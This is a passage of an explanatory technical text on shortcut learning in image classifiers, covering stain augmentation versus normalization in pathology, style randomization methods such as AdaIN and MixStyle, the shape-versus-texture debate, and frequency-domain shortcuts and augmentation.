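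Tellez and colleagues tested both approaches on four tasks, such as finding tumor tissue in lymph nodes. All training images came from one Dutch hospital. Eight of the nine test sets came from other laboratories, and the ninth came from the same hospital but was stained and scanned differently. For each task, they trained five small networks on each of 38 combinations of normalization and augmentation, 760 networks in total. The table gives the AUC on two of the lymph-node test sets and each combination's average rank over all nine sets, where 1 is best and 38 worst.

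| Normalization | Augmentation beyond rotation and mirroring | AUC, lymph-umcu | AUC, lymph-lpe | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.406 | 0.563 | 37.6 |
| None | shape, noise, brightness, contrast | 0.177 | 0.634 | 36.2 |
| None | the same plus light stain jitter | 0.968 | 0.976 | 1.2 |
| Grayscale | shape and noise | 0.941 | 0.820 | 27.7 |
| Grayscale | shape, noise, brightness, contrast | 0.961 | 0.962 | 12.2 |
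| Macenko | none | 0.902 | 0.896 | 32.8 |
| Macenko | shape, noise, brightness, contrast, strong hue and saturation jitter | 0.943 | 0.936 | 13.9 |

Light stain jitter, which changed each dye by at most 5%, came first without any normalization. It raised the AUC on lymph-umcu from 0.177 to 0.968. The grayscale rows match the yellow and blue example. On lymph-lpe, randomizing brightness and contrast as well as converting to grayscale raised the AUC from 0.820 to 0.962, which suggests that the laboratories' slides still differed in darkness after the conversion.

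No combination that used Macenko normalization or another classical method based on lookup tables beat grayscale with brightness and contrast jitter. Normalization also takes between 22 and 218 minutes for a large slide, whereas augmentation adds no computation after training. Color augmentation lowered performance by less than 1% on average on images like those in the training set. Unlike Delzer and Bender's slides, these training images all came from one hospital, so the results measure robustness to unfamiliar tints, not the removal of a shortcut.

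More recent results mostly agree, with some complications. Hua and Zhou (2026), in *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification*, recolored oral tissue images to imitate five hospitals and tested on each. Stain jitter reached an AUC of 89.4%, against 88.3% for Reinhard, 86.5% for Macenko and 82.7% for Vahadane normalization. Making the jitter four times stronger made no difference. But this test favors jitter, because the imitation hospitals differed by the same kind of dye adjustment that jitter applies. On images from 150 patients at other institutions, the jitter-trained network scored 58.0%, not far above chance. Hua and Zhou attribute this mainly to the higher magnification of the new images, which no color correction can fix.

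*Pyramid-level training with stain normalization for breast cancer lymph-node metastasis segmentation* (2026) found the reverse order for outlining tumors. The scores for overlap with the true outlines were 90.3 with Vahadane normalization, 89.1 with Macenko, 88.5 with no correction and 87.9 with augmentation alone. These are validation scores, so they may reflect fit to familiar slides more than transfer to a new laboratory.

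Normalization can also move images further from the reference they are meant to match. In *Staining normalization in histopathology*, Khan, Härkönen and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of staining by sending sections from the same tissue blocks to 66 laboratories in 11 countries. They then measured how close eight normalizers brought the images to a reference image, using a distance computed from a pretrained network's features. For skin, six of the eight left the images further from the reference than no normalization did. The study did not test classifiers, so the effect on diagnosis is unknown. The dataset is also useful for augmentation because it shows how wide a range the color jitter would have to cover.

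Most of this evidence comes from networks trained from scratch or fine-tuned. Pathology tools now often use a frozen foundation model with a small classifier on top, and Schoenpflug and colleagues argue that stain correction during training matters less in that setting. They tested 306 classifiers on colorectal cancer slides under four simulated staining conditions. Across conditions, the AUC varied by between 0.007 and 0.079 depending on the classifier, so some classifiers need almost no correction but others clearly need it. *SemaNorm* (2026) evaluates normalizers on a small stain-sensitive network because a robust one would hide the differences between them.

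Normalizing the input to a foundation model has unpredictable effects. In *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025), on the same set of unfamiliar images, it lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 58.9% for classifiers using UNI and raised it from 52.1% to 63.9% for those using Prov-GigaPath. Jitter may still help. When Hua and Zhou used stain-jittered images to train the classifier on top of a frozen model, the AUC rose from 87.9% to 92.3%, but they also replaced a linear classifier with a small network, so the jitter may not account for the whole gain.

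### When color is evidence

All of these methods assume that changing an image's colors doesn't change its correct label. This assumption fails when the task is to sort ripe tomatoes from unripe ones. Swapping red and green makes a ripe tomato look unripe while its label stays "ripe", and a network trained on such pictures can't use color. Even a hue shift of 36 degrees turns a red tomato orange, which could make it look half-ripe.

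Whether to randomize or remove color is less clear for skin lesions, because dermatologists treat several colors within one mole as a warning sign. Shifting the whole image's color preserves much of that variation, and a lesion darker than the surrounding skin stays darker. But the shift destroys absolute color, such as a particular shade of blue-black. Converting to grayscale loses more information, because two different colors within a mole can become the same gray.

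To measure how informative color is in stained tissue, Hua and Zhou trained a simple classifier on 37 color statistics that contained no information about location. It reached an AUC of 72.5% on unseen imitation hospitals. Hua and Zhou point out that malignant tissue tends to take up more hematoxylin. This may explain why normalization lowered accuracy in their comparison, and it is consistent with Tellez and colleagues' conclusion that color gave their networks useful information.

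Color augmentation can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on particular classes. *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) measured this on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 classes. Mild color jitter, applied to half of the images, raised average accuracy by 0.1 points. Most classes improved, but a significant number got worse, and stronger jitter lowered the average too. RandAugment, a set of random color and geometric changes, raised the average by about 0.5 points but lowered accuracy on a minority of classes by about 4 points. The classes that got worse were often pairs that differ in color or texture.

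Random recoloring makes the images of two classes overlap. This removes a shortcut if color is irrelevant to the class, but if color is what distinguishes the classes, the network has to give different labels to nearly identical images.

One remedy is to weaken the augmentation for a few classes. For random cropping, *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* shows that these should be the classes that the model wrongly predicts for other classes' images. Weakening the augmentation for 50 of them raised accuracy on the 50 worst-affected classes from 53.9% to 56.3%, and the overall average fell by only 0.1 points. Switching off augmentation for the affected classes themselves lowered their accuracy to 43.0%. Applying this remedy to color risks creating a new shortcut, because if training recolors some classes more than others, an unnatural color becomes a sign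 of the class.

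## Texture and style: randomizing surface appearance

Recoloring an image doesn't change its texture. A green and orange zebra still has stripes, so a network that recognizes zebras by their stripes can still do so. To randomize texture, a program needs a description of it that it can compute and change, usually one taken from inside a neural network.

Most of the classifiers in this section are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. Each filter produces one channel, a grid of numbers showing how strongly the filter's pattern appears at each position. One channel might respond to thin vertical lines, another to patches of orange.

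### Style as statistics that ignore position

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, define texture as an image region whose statistics are the same throughout. One bottle is an object, but a picture crammed with bottles counts as a texture. A description of texture should therefore record which patterns occur and how strongly, without recording where. The simplest one is the mean and standard deviation of each channel:

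μ_c = (1/HW) Σ_h Σ_w x_chw
σ_c = √[ (1/HW) Σ_h Σ_w (x_chw − μ_c)² ]

Here x_chw is the value of channel c at row h and column w of a grid with H rows and W columns. For example, a channel on a 2×2 grid with 2 in both left positions and 6 in both right ones has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. Rearranging the values into a checkerboard changes neither number. Researchers use "style" for these means and standard deviations across a layer, and for related statistics such as the correlations between channels.

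Style transfer gives one image the style of another. Huang and Belongie (2017), in *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization*, do this with a single formula, AdaIN, which they apply to each channel:

AdaIN(x, y) = σ(y) · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + μ(y)

Let x be the activations for a photograph and y those for a painting. If the painting's channel has mean 10 and standard deviation 1, the photograph's values 2, 2, 6, 6 become 9, 9, 11, 11. The values on the right are still higher than those on the left, so the result keeps the photograph's layout but has the painting's statistics. Huang and Belongie generate an image by running both images through the first layers of a fixed pretrained network, applying the formula, and passing the result to a second network that they trained to turn activations back into pixels.

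This notion of style covers more than texture. Dreyer and colleagues brightened X-rays by replacing each pixel value v with 0.7v + 76.5. A filter in the first layer computes a weighted sum of pixel values, so each value x in its channel becomes 0.7x plus a constant. This changes the channel's mean and standard deviation but not its spatial pattern, so in that layer the brightness cue is purely a matter of style.

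### Three randomizers

**Stylized-ImageNet.** Geirhos and colleagues used AdaIN to give every ImageNet training photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a set of 79,434, and kept the original labels. They stylized each photograph once, before training. A stylized photograph of a lemur keeps the animal's outline, but its fur becomes brushwork that carries no information about lemurs.

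To check that local texture no longer revealed the class, they used BagNets, networks that can only combine evidence from small patches of the image. A BagNet with 9 by 9 pixel patches had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but only 10.0% of stylized ones. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network, fell much less, from 92.9% to 79.0%.

Training on stylized images alone lowered ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy on ordinary photographs from 76.1% to 60.2%. Training on both kinds of image and then fine-tuning on photographs raised it to 76.7%.

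**MixStyle.** Painting every image in advance takes a lot of computation and a collection of paintings. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Domain Generalization with MixStyle*, instead blend the styles of training images inside the classifier. A network processes its training images in batches, and MixStyle works on one batch at a time:

1. Pair each image with another from the same batch, whose activations are x̃.
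2. Compute the mean and standard deviation of every channel for both images.
3. Draw a weight λ between 0 and 1 and blend the statistics: γ = λσ(x) + (1 − λ)σ(x̃) and β = λμ(x) + (1 − λ)μ(x̃).
4. Replace the activations with γ · (x − μ(x)) / σ(x) + β, and leave the label alone.

The default distribution for λ puts most values near 0 or 1. The module acts with probability one half during training and never afterwards.

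Zhou and colleagues tested the method on PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. They trained on three sources and tested on the one left out. Average accuracy rose from 79.5% to 82.8% when images were paired at random, and to 83.7% when the two images in a pair came from different sources. On sketches, pairing across sources raised accuracy from 69.2% to 75.9%.

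MixStyle helped after the first three blocks of the network, but adding it after the fourth and last block lowered average accuracy to 75.6%, below the uncorrected network. Zhou and colleagues explain that the last block feeds the mean of each channel straight to the classifier, so those means have to carry information about the class, and mixing them disrupts it.

PACS measures robustness to unfamiliar styles, since every source contains every class. The default settings look too weak to correct for a texture that is correlated with the class. Suppose two equally common classes each have their own texture. The module acts half of the time, half of the random partners belong to the other class, and half of the draws of λ favor the partner's style. An image therefore takes on mostly the other class's style about one time in eight, and its texture still matches its label the rest of the time.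 To make style independent of class, the module would have to act on every image and replace its whole style with a random partner's.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, avoided the dependence on partners by drawing the new means at random from −1 to 1 and the new standard deviations from 0.1 to 1. They then cut test images into 16 tiles and shuffled them, which destroys the object's shape but keeps its texture. An ordinary network classified 67.2% of the shuffled images correctly and one trained with random statistics classified 42.0% correctly, so the second evidently relied less on texture.

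**Random convolutions.** Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions*, need neither paintings nor partners. They pass each training image through a convolutional layer whose weights they draw afresh every time:

1. Pick a filter size k at random from 1, 3, 5 and 7 pixels.
2. Draw the weights from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/(3k²), which keeps the output values in roughly the same range as the input.
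3. Replace each of the three color values at a pixel with its own weighted sum of the 3k² numbers in the surrounding square.
4. Use the result as the training image half of the time, or blend it with the original in random proportions.

With k = 1, the sum includes no neighboring pixels, so the operation is a random recoloring. Larger filters smear details smaller than the filter and keep larger shapes. Since the same weights apply everywhere in the image, the operation can fade or recolor a zebra's stripes but can't change their spacing, which a network could still use as a cue.

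Xu and colleagues optionally add a consistency penalty. They make three random versions of an image, average the three predictions, and penalize each prediction's distance from the average. On PACS, using an older and weaker network than Zhou and colleagues did, they obtained these accuracies:

| Training method | Photographs | Sketches | Average of four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.8% | 55.3% | 66.6% |
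| Grayscale | 83.9% | 60.1% | 66.9% |
| Random convolutions, blended | 86.6% | 69.7% | 70.5% |
| The same with consistency penalty | 81.8% | 72.0% | 69.6% |

Sketches have no color and little texture, so a network that ignores both does better on them. On photographs, texture helps identify the object, and the version that suppresses texture most loses five points. Xu and colleagues warn that invariance to local texture may lower accuracy in fine-grained recognition, where classes such as related species can differ mainly in surface appearance.

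The randomizers differ in what they leave intact:

| Method | What it replaces | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Stylized-ImageNet | colors and fine surface detail | outlines and large parts of the object |
| MixStyle | each channel's mean and standard deviation in early layers | where in the image each channel is strong or weak |
| Random convolutions | colors, contrast and details smaller than the filter | larger shapes and the spacing of repeated patterns |

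### The cue-conflict test and the shape-bias score

Stylized-ImageNet was a response to a claim about ordinary networks, which Geirhos and colleagues based on the cue-conflict test. They took 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, such as elephant skin, in 16 categories. Style transfer then gave objects the texture of another category, producing 1,280 images like the cat with elephant skin. A person or network that answers "cat" has followed the shape, and one that answers "elephant" has followed the texture. If n_s answers match the shape and n_t match the texture, then

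shape bias = n_s / (n_s + n_t)

The score excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. People scored 95.9%, while four standard CNNs scored between 17.2% and 42.9%, with ResNet-50 at 22.1%. After training on Stylized-ImageNet, ResNet-50 scored 81%. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CNNs trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape because texture is enough to classify ImageNet images. Most researchers accepted this for several years.

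Later work found several faults in the test. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, object to measuring shape bias as a ratio. A network that names 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures. The score can also rise when a network gets worse at textures but no better at shapes.

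Cue-conflict images are hard to recognize. When Kim and colleagues let CNNs choose among all the ImageNet classes, the networks named the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The shape-bias score leaves out the other 75% of answers, which named neither. People also agreed less about the textures than the shapes. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, 88 participants reached 0.29 for textures and 0.73 for shapes.

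Burgert and colleagues add that the texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives a network more texture evidence than shape evidence. The human participants answered by clicking icons that showed the outlines of the categories, which may have nudged them toward shape.

*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tests shape recognition separately from the ability to ignore texture. It uses pairs of images generated from the same 16 square tiles, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A network gets credit only if it names both. Since the tiles are identical, suppressing texture can't raise the score. Stylized training greatly raised the shape-bias score but barely changed the score on these pairs. It may therefore mostly teach a network to rely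 less on texture, and do much less to teach it to recognize how an object's parts are arranged. Relying less on texture may be enough to correct a texture shortcut.

### Suppressing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues propose a different measurement. A cat with elephant skin shows which cue wins when two disagree, but in ordinary images they agree, and what matters there is how much accuracy a network loses without one of them. They chose 50 ImageNet images for each of the 16 categories and showed them to networks and to 20 people, either intact or with one cue suppressed:

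- **Global shape:** cut the image into a 3 by 3 grid of tiles and shuffle them.
- **Local shape:** do the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up the object's parts.
- **Texture:** apply a bilateral filter, which smooths fine detail but mostly spares strong edges.
- **Color:** convert to grayscale.

The table shows what share of its original accuracy each model kept. ConvNeXtV2 is a recent CNN, and CLIP is a network trained to match images with their captions.

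| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Color suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

Shuffling the tiles should barely affect a network that recognizes objects by texture alone, because each tile keeps its texture. But ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy, and Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape. Better training of the same architecture considerably reduces this reliance. In a separate analysis of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, 88% depended more on local shape than on texture. Zebras, spider's webs and stone walls were among the classes that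 depended unusually little on local shape.

Suppressing the same cues gave different results in other fields. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on five datasets each of everyday photographs, medical images and aerial or satellite images. Shape mattered most for the photographs. The medical networks depended most on color, apart from one trained on chest X-rays, which have no color. For the aerial and satellite networks, performance dropped most when texture was suppressed, presumably because texture distinguishes a field from a housing estate.

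The comparison between shape and texture is imperfect because an accuracy loss depends both on how much the network uses a cue and on how much of that cue the operation removes. By Burgert and colleagues' measures, shuffling into 36 tiles left 18% of the shape information, while the bilateral filter left 52% of the texture information. The loss for shape may be larger partly because shuffling removed more of its cue than the filter did.

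Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, try to put both operations on one scale. They describe each image with a fixed set of hand-designed features, and compute S_B, the spread between the categories' averages, and S_W, the spread within categories. The damage done by an operation is

1 − (S_B / S_W after the operation) / (S_B / S_W before it)

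Zero means the categories are as easy to separate as before. Jiang and colleagues then compared Gaussian blur, which suppresses texture, with smooth warping, which suppresses shape, with the damage held equal. All five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy from the blur, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

This evidence isn't decisive either. Blur softens outlines as well as textures, and one of Jiang and colleagues' shape measures fell to 57% of its original value under blur. Their features also depend on a pattern's position in the image, so their scale may overstate how much warping harms a network that tolerates small displacements. The change from shuffling to warping as the shape operation makes the two studies even harder to compare.

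Kim and colleagues avoid suppression by testing networks on 6,000 images that contain almost only shape or almost only texture. A network gets more credit the higher it ranks the correct label. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on these images, where 0.5 means no preference, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

The old claim that CNNs trained on ImageNet are strongly biased toward texture therefore looks overstated, but whether they rely more on shape or texture depends on the measure. The differences between fields are better supported, because Burgert and colleagues measure them by comparing the same operation across datasets.

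### Shape bias and robustness

Geirhos and colleagues also reported that training on both photographs and stylized images made networks more robust to noise, fog and other corruptions, reducing an overall measure of error on 15 corruptions from 76.7 to 69.3. They attributed the improvement to the shape bias. But stylizing images also exposes the network to a great variety of appearances, in addition to making texture uninformative.

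Mummadi and colleagues separated the effect of shape from that of varied style by training networks on edge maps, which are line drawings extracted automatically from photographs. Edge maps keep the shape but have almost no texture and no variety of style. The experiments used 20 ImageNet classes, and each network trained first on its special images, then on those images together with ordinary photographs. The table shows how many answers matched the shape and how many matched the texture in 100 cue-conflict images, along with the shape-bias score calculated from those counts.

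| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylized photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylized edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Photographs blended with stylized edge maps | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

The network trained on edge maps named four times as many shapes as the ordinary one but was slightly less robust. The most robust network had a fairly low shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is mostly a byproduct. The table also illustrates Kim and colleagues' objection to the ratio, because the network trained on stylized photographs has a higher score than the one trained on edge maps even though it named fewer shapes.

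Mummadi and colleagues also froze an ordinary network and retrained only the scale and offset that its normalization layers apply to each channel. Retraining on blurred images raised accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%. Retraining on stylized images raised the number of shape answers on a larger set of 400 cue-conflict images from 63 to 130. The network had evidently already computed useful shape features but given them little weight. The experiment reveals what the network contains, but it is not a practical correction because the retraining used the same kind of distortion as the test.

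### When style randomization corrects a shortcut

Randomizing style removes a shortcut only if the shortcut is part of the style, such as texture or brightness. Burgert and colleagues' method can show that a network uses texture, but not whether it should. If a network that classifies aerial images depends on texture, it is probably using the real evidence, and randomizing texture would make it worse. To find out whether texture is a shortcut, one can compare the network's accuracy across groups defined by class and texture.

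Style randomization can do harm with other shortcuts. Some networks, for example, use gender to predict hair color in CelebA. Stylizing the faces would leave most signs of gender recognizable but replace the hair color, which the network is supposed to classify.

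## Frequency shortcuts and augmentation in the frequency domain

Some cues are easiest to describe as waves. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, each with its own spacing, direction, strength and position. The Fourier transform calculates which waves an image contains. A cue that affects every pixel may consist of a single wave, so it can have an exact location among the frequencies even though it has no location in the image.

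### Amplitude and phase

For one channel of an image with H rows and W columns, the transform is

F(u, v) = Σ_h Σ_w x_hw · e^(−2πi(uh/H + vw/W))

Each wave repeats u times from top to bottom and v times from left to right, where u and v are whole numbers. Its coefficient F(u, v) is a complex number that encodes the wave's strength, called the amplitude A(u, v), and its position, called the phase P(u, v). Waves that repeat only a few times (low frequencies) make up smooth shading and large forms, while waves that repeat many times (high frequencies) make up fine detail. The inverse transform, F⁻¹, rebuilds the image exactly from its amplitudes and phases.

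A row of four pixels with the values 3, 1, 3, 1 is a constant 2 plus a wave that alternates between +1 and −1. Shifting the row by one pixel gives 1, 3, 1, 3. The amplitudes, which are the sizes of the constant and the wave, stay the same, but the wave's phase changes because it has moved by half a cycle.

Now take a grayscale image of 224 by 224 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and add a faint pattern of vertical stripes:

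x′_hw = x_hw + 0.02 · cos(2π · 20w / 224)

The wave changes almost every pixel, but none by more than 0.02, which is about 5 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. A region mask would have to cover practically the whole image. In the Fourier transform, only the coefficients at (0, 20) and (0, −20) change, each by 0.02 × 224² / 2 ≈ 502. There are two because the transform represents a wave at both a positive and a negative frequency. The other 50,174 coefficients stay the same, so a mask over those two would cover the whole cue and almost none of the evidence.

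A brightness shift is also simple to describe in the frequency domain. The shift that Dreyer and colleagues applied to X-rays multiplies every amplitude by 0.7, adds a constant to the coefficient at (0, 0), which is the sum of all pixel values, and leaves every phase unchanged. Random scanner noise changes nearly every coefficient, so it has no location in frequency or in the image.

### Finding the frequencies a network relies on

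*What do neural networks learn in image classification* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) defines a frequency shortcut as a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognize a class. The definition does not require the frequencies to be spurious. A zebra's stripes, for example, occupy particular frequencies and are good evidence of a zebra, so a frequency shortcut does not always fail in use.

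Wang and colleagues first built artificial images in four classes from waves in four frequency bands. One class contained waves from only one band. They made four versions of the dataset, moving that band from the lowest frequencies to the highest, and in every version the network learned to recognize this class first. They then removed two of the four bands from the test images. Networks trained on two of the datasets still recognized a class about as well as before, even though its original images contained all four bands, so they had evidently learned to use only part of its spectrum.

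These results seem to contradict a well-known finding that networks learn low frequencies first. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, explain that the word has two meanings. In the older finding, frequency describes how rapidly a network's output varies as its input changes. Here it describes how rapidly brightness varies across an image. For this second kind, He and colleagues cite a formula for how a convolutional filter develops during training:

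d|r_j|² / dt = c · |r_j|² · |φ_j| · (s − a)

Here r_j is the filter's coefficient at frequency j, and φ_j is the coefficient at the same frequency of a main pattern in the class averages. The number s measures how strongly that pattern is associated with the labels, a measures how much of this association the network has learned so far, and c is a constant. The filter grows fastest at the frequencies where φ_j is large, whether they are low or high, and it stops growing when a reaches s. The formula comes from an analysis of linear networks, so it is at best a guide for ordinary networks, but it suggests that changing the spectrum of the training images changes which frequencies a network learns.

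For photographs, Wang and colleagues compared the average amplitude at each frequency across the ten ImageNet classes in ImageNet-10. Zebras had more amplitude than most other classes at middle and high frequencies, and hummingbirds had less than the others at almost every frequency. The network learned both classes early in training.

To find the frequencies that a trained network uses for a class, they followed four steps:

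1. Delete one frequency from all three color channels of the images of that class.
2. Record how much the network's loss increases.
3. Repeat this for every frequency and keep the 5% whose removal increases the loss most. These form the class's dominant frequency map.
4. Filter the test images of all ten classes so that only those frequencies remain, and classify them.

The last step gives the true positive rate, which is the share of the class's own images that the network still recognizes, and the false positive rate, which is the share of other classes' images that it now assigns to the class. Wang and colleagues count a class as having a frequency shortcut if both rates are high.

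ResNet-18, a small standard network, recognized 96% of ordinary zebra photographs. When the images were filtered to keep only 5% of their frequencies, it recognized 80% of the zebras but also labeled 11.8% of the other images as zebras, up from 0.2% before filtering. Container ships showed the same pattern. The network recognized 54% of them after filtering and labeled 18.9% of the other images as container ships. For oxen, the share it recognized fell from 92% to 2%, so no small set of frequencies seemed to be enough to recognize them.

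The frequencies that remain can form a texture, a shape or a color. The zebra shortcut is a texture, and the network confidently labeled a person in zebra-print clothes as a zebra. In a network trained on stylized photographs, the shortcut for Siamese cats was based on shape. False positive rates need some caution because an image reduced to 5% of its waves looks unlike anything in the training set. Keeping a few strong waves can also make almost any picture look striped, so some of the false zebras may come from the filter.

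### Frequency shortcuts across all of ImageNet

Deleting frequencies one at a time is slow. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts*, estimate that it would take 8,500 hours on one graphics processor for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. It also overlooks frequencies that matter only in combination. Their replacement takes 220 hours and works from coarse to fine:

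1. Divide the spectrum into blocks of 56 by 56 frequencies.
2. Pick 60% of the blocks at random, filter training images to those frequencies, and measure the network's loss on each class. Do this many times.
3. For each class, keep the selections with the lowest loss.
4. Pick 60% again from within a kept selection, using smaller blocks, and continue until the blocks are 2 by 2.

After six stages, the final map again holds about 5% of the spectrum (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.05). The older search keeps the frequencies whose removal hurts the network most, while this one keeps frequencies that are sufficient together.

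On ImageNet-10, with the same type of network, the older search found strong shortcuts (a true positive rate of at least 60%) only for zebras and Siamese cats, while the new one found them for six classes. The true positive rate on filtered images rose from 2% with the older search to 90% with the new one for oxen, and from 8% to 88% for airliners. A low score from the older search therefore doesn't show that a network has no frequency shortcut.

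Repeated searches on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, also selected different frequencies for airplanes each time, although the filtered images looked similar. The stripe in the example above has one exact location, but different sets of waves can produce a natural feature such as the edge of a wing.

At ImageNet scale, Wang and colleagues count a class as a shortcut class if the network recognizes more than a chosen share of its filtered images. They no longer use the false positive rate. They tested two ResNets and two transformers, and compared accuracy on shortcut classes with accuracy on the rest:

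| Test images | What happens to texture | Accuracy on shortcut classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet and a newer set collected in the same way | kept | higher than on other classes |
| Images with noise, blur or weather effects | mostly kept | higher |
| Hand-drawn sketches | mostly lost | about the same |
| Renditions such as paintings, cartoons and toys | lost or replaced | lower |

The comparison is between different classes, so part of the advantage in the first two rows may only mean that classes with a distinctive texture are easier to classify. The results on renditions are more informative, because the classes that did better in the first two rows do worse there.

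A network that relies on a frequency shortcut can still learn other features. CCT, a compact transformer, had the strongest reliance of the four networks, yet it scored 57.7% on corrupted images against 48.9% for ResNet-50, which had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images. In some cases, though, the shortcut does seem to crowd out other evidence. ResNet-18 recognized 66% of complete photographs of window screens but 94% of those filtered to the class's dominant frequencies, so the other 95% of the spectrum lowered its accuracy.

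### Low-frequency shortcuts and spectral pruning

ImageNet mostly contains objects with recognizable outlines, but in images of tissue slides, fabrics or gravel, fine patterns distinguish the classes, and the low frequencies mainly contain shading and camera effects. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that networks trained on such images get most of their accuracy from a few of the lowest frequencies, even though the higher ones are more informative.

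Şirin and colleagues used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform that represents an image with cosine waves only. Its coefficients form a grid with the lowest frequency in the top-left corner, and they treated each diagonal of the grid as one frequency component. To measure how much a network relies on a component, they deleted it from the test images and recorded the drop in accuracy. The corresponding correction, spectral pruning, deletes the first few diagonals from every training and test image, converts the images back to pixels, and trains a new network from scratch.

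Pruning raised accuracy on ordinary test images by up to 10% on the texture tasks, but by only 0.6% on CIFAR-10. On slides of colorectal tissue, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 84% to 88%, compared with 90% for Hibou-L, a pathology foundation model more than ten times as large, and 82% for CONCH, another pathology foundation model. These gains are unusual because a shortcut normally raises accuracy on test images from the same source as the training data, whereas here learning the easier feature lowered it.

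The pruned networks may have improved both because they lost a misleading cue and because their inputs were better scaled. Low frequencies hold most of the energy in an image, and Şirin and colleagues rescaled each pruned dataset by its own standard deviation, which magnifies the fine detail that remains.

Fog adds mostly low-frequency haze. It cut the accuracy of unpruned networks on the texture tasks by as much as 70%, and pruning recovered up to 40%. Blur mainly damages high frequencies, so it barely affected the unpruned networks. Pruning sometimes raised and sometimes lowered accuracy on blurred images, because the pruned networks had learned better features but blur damages those features. Galaxy and satellite images can be classified partly by their large shapes. On these images, pruning lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1% and raised accuracy on corrupted images by 3% to 7%.

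Pretraining helped some networks and not others. Şirin and colleagues trained a linear classifier on top of several frozen foundation models to recognize types of ground. DinoV2 gained up to 1.5% from pruning, DinoV3 was stable when only the first few components were removed, and CLIP's accuracy dropped sharply because it depended heavily on those components. Lu, Juodelyte and colleagues found in *Exploring connections of spectral analysis and transfer learning in medical imaging* that networks pretrained on natural images learn different frequencies first than networks pretrained on medical images. A network overfits to an artifact when the artifact's frequencies match the ones the network tends to learn.

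Pruning is a crude way to correct a known cue. Deleting the lowest component removes an image's average brightness, but the brightened X-rays also have 30% less contrast at every other frequency, which would still distinguish them. Pruning also has to run on every image the finished classifier receives. Şirin and colleagues present it mainly as a way to diagnose the problem and do not claim that it is the best remedy.

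### Changing the spectrum during training

Augmentation in the frequency domain works on the same principle as random recoloring: it varies the cue and keeps the label. The simplest version mixes the amplitudes of two images. *Fourier-based Augmented Co-Teacher* (FACT), the method of *A Fourier-based Framework for Domain Generalization* (2021), takes an image x and a partner x̃ and computes

Â = (1 − λ) · A(x) + λ · A(x̃)
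x̂ = F⁻¹(Â, P(x))

where λ is a random weight between 0 and 1. The new image has the phases of x, so its edges stay roughly in place, but its contrast, tint and overall texture move toward those of the partner. This relies on the assumption that phase carries the content of a picture. FACT also keeps a slowly updated copy of the network as a teacher and penalizes disagreement between predictions for the original and the mixed image.

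Amplitude mixing suits the brightness cue because that cue leaves every phase unchanged. As with MixStyle, though, partial mixing only weakens the cue, and removing it would require λ = 1 and mixing partners from random classes. The faint stripes are harder to remove because adding the same wave to every image of a class pulls the phase at that frequency toward one fixed value, and the mixed image keeps that phase.

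A different approach is to add waves to the training images. Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio (2024), in *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, draw a random frequency f and direction ω for each color channel and build the wave

B(h, w) = R · sin(2πf(h cos ω + w sin ω − π/4))

where h and w give the position in the image and R is chosen so that the squares of all the wave's values sum to 1. They multiply the wave by a random strength σ, add it to the channel, and clip the result to the range from 0 to 1. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, R is about 0.0063, so the faint stripes above would have a strength of about 3.

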